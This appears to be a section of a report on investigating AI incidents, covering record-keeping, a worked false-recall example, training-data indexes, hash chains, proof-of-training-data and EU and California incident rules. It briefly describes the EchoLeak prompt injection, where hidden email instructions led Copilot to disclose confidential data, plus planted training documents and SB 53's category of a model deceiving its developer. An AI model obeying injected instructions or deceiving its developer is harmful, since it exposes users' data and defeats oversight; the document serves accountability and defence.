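Once a moderator has deleted a planted comment and the account that posted it, an investigator can trace the comment only if somebody else kept a copy. Missing records also stopped several of the real inquiries. Outsiders can't tell which passages DuckDuckGo's model read before it gave a date for Trump's death, and the prompts that xAI published did not include the line the company later blamed for Grok's posts. Developers could keep most of what an investigator needs, but no law requires them to keep all of it, and some of it is private conversations or trade secrets.

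### What to keep

An input can enter a system at several points, and each needs its own records:

| Where the input enters | Record | What an investigator learns from it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Conversation log, with the time and model version | Whether the model gave this answer, and whether the user pushed for it | A forged screenshot can pass for a real fault |
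| System prompt | Dated copies of the text sent to the model and of the code that assembles it | Whether the developer changed something just before the fault began | Nobody can rule out a change by the developer |
| Retrieval | Copies of the fetched pages, with the time and each page's rank | What the model read | Nobody can repeat the test once the pages change |
| Live learning | Users' messages in order, with account identifiers | Whose messages changed the system | Echoed and learned phrases look alike |
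| Post-training: feedback | Rater and account identifiers, and the raters' instructions | Whether a few accounts supplied the suspect ratings | One person with 50 accounts looks like 50 people |
| Post-training: rewards | Every version of the reward, with dates | What the developer was rewarding when the habit appeared | A badly set reward is hard to tell from bad ratings |
| Pretraining | Source address and crawl date of each document | Where the text came from and when a crawler collected it | Copies of one rumour look like independent reports |
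| Any stage of training | Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model | At which stage the fault appeared | The developer has to train the model again to find out |

The system prompt record has to contain the final text that the model received, including anything a program added, as happened with Grok. Scores from training also matter. By comparing them, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward. For ratings, account identifiers show which users to question, just as the changes stored on a server in federated learning show which participant to question.

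### A false recall, from answer to verdict

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a child's car seat called the Tornby is safe. The chatbot replies that the manufacturer has recalled the seat because its buckle opens in a crash. The manufacturer has issued no such recall and accuses a competitor of planting the story.

The parent has only a screenshot, so the developer starts with the conversation log, which confirms that the screenshot is real and that the parent asked a neutral question. None of the 85 conversations about the Tornby before 1 June mentioned a recall, but 61 of the 90 since then have. Without the log, the developer would not know whether the screenshot was real or when the answers began, and the inquiry could stop here.

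The chatbot had searched the web, so the developer next opens the stored pages. They come from the manufacturer and two shops, and none mentions a recall. Given the same pages again, the chatbot mentions a recall in 34 of 50 runs. With search turned off, it does so in 36, so the search is not the cause. A developer without copies would have to search again, and by now the results would include news stories about the false recall, which the developer could easily mistake for its cause.

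The system prompt and the code around it have not changed since April, but the developer replaced version 7 of the model with version 8 on 1 June. Version 7 never mentions a recall in 50 runs with the same prompt and pages. Without a saved copy of version 7, the developer would know only that the fault began on the day of the update.

The developer saved a checkpoint of version 8 after each stage of training. When given the start of a sentence about the Tornby, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining already mentions a recall in 33 of 50 runs, so the later ratings and rewards did not create the fault. If that checkpoint had not shown the fault, the developer would have compared the reward versions and looked at who supplied the ratings. Without any checkpoints, the developer would have had to investigate every stage.

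A search of version 8's pretraining text finds 412 similarly worded documents about a Tornby recall, compared with 3 in version 7's. The crawler collected nearly all of them in the same week. Their source addresses lead to the online archives of local newspapers. The articles date from March 2011, when the manufacturer recalled an older seat with the same name. The developer had added these archives for version 8, and its cleaning program had removed the dates. Without the addresses, investigators would have only 412 near-identical texts by unknown authors that looked like a campaign, and the competitor would still be the main suspect.

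For the last test, the developer takes a checkpoint from shortly before it added the archives and continues training two copies, one with the 412 articles and one without. The first mentions a recall in 31 of 50 runs and the second in 2. The developer concludes that ambient data caused the false answers after a change to the training data. To find out whether the missing dates mattered, the developer would have to train a third copy on the articles with their dates restored.

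### Searching the training data

That inquiry required a way to search the training text for one product's name. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built an index for such searches. It covers 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web pages from FineWeb-2, which the SwissAI project had filtered to train a language model. Like the index of a book, it lists where each word occurs, so a program can find a phrase without reading all the text. It also stores each document's web address. Processing the 634 gigabytes of German text took nearly eight hours.

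Searches for a phrase in the German index took less than a tenth of a second on average. Searches that allowed for misspellings took about 3.5 seconds, although the figure in the paper's abstract is under two. An investigator may need the slower search, because people who plant text often vary the wording.

The researchers also checked whether the index could find passages of up to 300 words taken from the Swiss German pages. It found at least 98.7% of them at every length. But the Swiss German part is only 113 megabytes, so the larger indexes still need a test like this.

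A page can contain a claim without supporting it. When the researchers searched an index of English pages for "vaccines cause autism", the top five results included one page that presented the claim as fact and another that posed it as a question and answered no. Counting results alone would therefore overestimate how much of the training text supports the claim.

### Hash chains and signatures

A developer under suspicion might alter its own logs, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and the chain calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint.

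Suppose a company logs which version of its system prompt it switches on each day: version 12 on Monday, version 15 on Tuesday and, after complaints, the older version 11 on Wednesday. As a toy hash function, add the version number to the previous fingerprint, multiply by 37 and keep the last two digits:

| Entry | Version | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | (0 + 12) × 37 = 444 | 44 |
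| Tuesday | 15 | (44 + 15) × 37 = 2,183 | 83 |
| Wednesday | 11 | (83 + 11) × 37 = 3,478 | 78 |

On Wednesday evening, the company gives that day's fingerprint, 78, to an outside auditor. If the company later changes Tuesday's entry to 14, Tuesday's fingerprint becomes 46 and Wednesday's becomes 09, which doesn't match the auditor's number.

The toy version is easy to cheat, because also changing Wednesday's entry to 48 would return the fingerprint to 78. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

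A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the log since the auditor received the number, but not that the log was true or complete to begin with. If no outsider holds a fingerprint, the company can rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain.

A digital signature identifies who vouches for a record. The signer calculates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The operator of a web crawler could sign every page the crawler saves, together with the page's address and the time. This would create a provenance record, which shows where a piece of data came from, when, and who handled it.

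The signature proves that the holder of the key vouched for exactly this text, but the text may still be false, and the signer may have given the wrong date. The operators of a Pravda site could put a valid signature on every article. If several sites used the same key, though, the key would connect them, much as a shared IP address does.

### Proof of training data

Even a well-kept log of training data may not match the data a company used to train its model. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general claims about their data that nobody could verify.

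*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains one proposed solution, proof-of-learning. The developer gives a verifier a series of encrypted checkpoints and lists the data it used between each checkpoint and the next. The verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the second checkpoint.

Repeating every step would mean training the whole model again, so a verifier would probably check a sample. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, the developer lied about 10 of them, and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one lie is about 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Brief training on hidden data would therefore usually go undetected.

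*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed further checks as part of what it calls proof-of-training-data. One requires the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The developer then can't try many seeds and keep one that hides something.

Another check relies on a model briefly doing better on examples it has just learned from. If the developer lists a document it never used, the next checkpoint should show no improvement on that document. In experiments, the researchers' procedures caught every attack known from earlier work on proof-of-learning.

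Even a perfect proof would show only which documents the model was trained on. If a developer unknowingly trained on 250 planted documents and listed them all, its proof would be valid, but the verifier would learn nothing about who wrote them.

### What the law requires

The main rules in the European Union and California concern logs and reports of serious incidents:

| Rule | Applies from | Who must comply | What it requires |
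|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 August 2026 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports and investigations of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents |
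| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Reports of "critical safety incidents" |

"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, but not most chatbots. *Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events throughout their lives. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* summarises another article, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

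None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. This is the nearest the AI Act comes to protecting evidence, though the provider doesn't have to wait for permission. Article 73 has applied since August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the EU has postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the article will probably have little effect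 before December 2027.

Article 55, which matters more for chatbots, requires developers of the most advanced models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

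The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets detailed incident reporting rules for the companies that sign it, which include most of the relevant developers. Signatories must report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, send updates every four weeks and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) puts the first deadline at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

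A root cause analysis would often need many of the records in the first table. But a draft of the code called for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable", so a company that kept few records could comply by reporting that it couldn't reconstruct much.

The July 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a stronger power over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. When the office checks whether a company is obeying the Act, it can order the company to keep all the data and documents needed for the check, but this can't bring back logs the company has already deleted.

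California's *SB 53* (2025) covers much rarer events. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Tay's tweets and Grok's posts would fall far short of this definition.

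The developer has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not cover the cause. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will learn little from them. An anonymised summary is due each year from 1 January 2027.

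None of these laws requires all the records in the first table. The EU's logging duty comes closest, but it doesn't mention fetched pages, old rewards, rater accounts or checkpoints.

### Access for investigators

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a more complete set of records for investigating incidents. It divides causes into system factors, such as training data and system prompts; contextual factors, such as web pages and tools; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking an instruction. It then matches each kind of cause to the records that would reveal it. For example, fetched pages help identify contextual factors, and logs of changes to the model help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning can help identify all three, though it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

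Under one proposal, an incident report would give the exact model version, the settings, the tools the agent used and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete logs and a record of what changed in each version, including its training data, feedback and code, and share them with investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators might also get to run the same version of the model, possibly on the developer's premises.

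Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose confidential data. The public notices described the attack but not how Copilot processed the email or what its filters checked. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. They also couldn't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

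Public incident databases don't solve this problem, because they rely mostly on news stories and voluntary reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

Ezell and colleagues cite some precedent for letting outsiders work with a developer. The UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. In July 2025, nobody outside xAI could check the company's explanation of its incident. Investigators with access to a company's models and records could do so, but only if the company still had the relevant records.

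### Storage, secrecy and privacy

Ezell and colleagues list storage costs among the reasons developers delete logs. Companies that serve millions of users should be able to afford to store both text and model checkpoints. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and reads ten web pages for each, at 10 kilobytes a page. Saving every page would take 1 terabyte a day, or 30 terabytes a month, and less if the company stores repeated pages only once. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints would take about 14 terabytes.

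Trade secrets are a stronger objection. Checkpoints and reward versions would help a competitor copy a model, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that commercial concerns may make developers unwilling to reveal them. But a developer can keep a record without publishing it. Under SB 53, a company may black out trade secrets in its published safety documents but must keep the unredacted information for five years. A similar rule could cover training records, with access limited to investigators.

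Privacy is the hardest problem, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Replacing names with code numbers helps only a little, since the conversation itself may identify the person. To detect coordination, an investigator also needs to link everything one account did over time, and that linking makes a log intrusive.

A developer could keep fetched pages longer than conversations, since most of the pages are public. But a set of pages about a rare disease reveals something about the person who asked, and an investigator who has the pages but not the question can't repeat the test.

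In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Thirty days would have been enough to investigate Grok's outbreak, which xAI explained within a week, but a slow change such as the spread of goblins can take months to notice. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. Where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money, they suggest a longer period from the start.

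Storing conversations for longer can be contentious. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The newspaper wanted them as possible evidence of copying. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. An order limited to conversations about a particular subject or from a particular week would have exposed far fewer people, but a court can write such an order only when it already knows which conversations matter.
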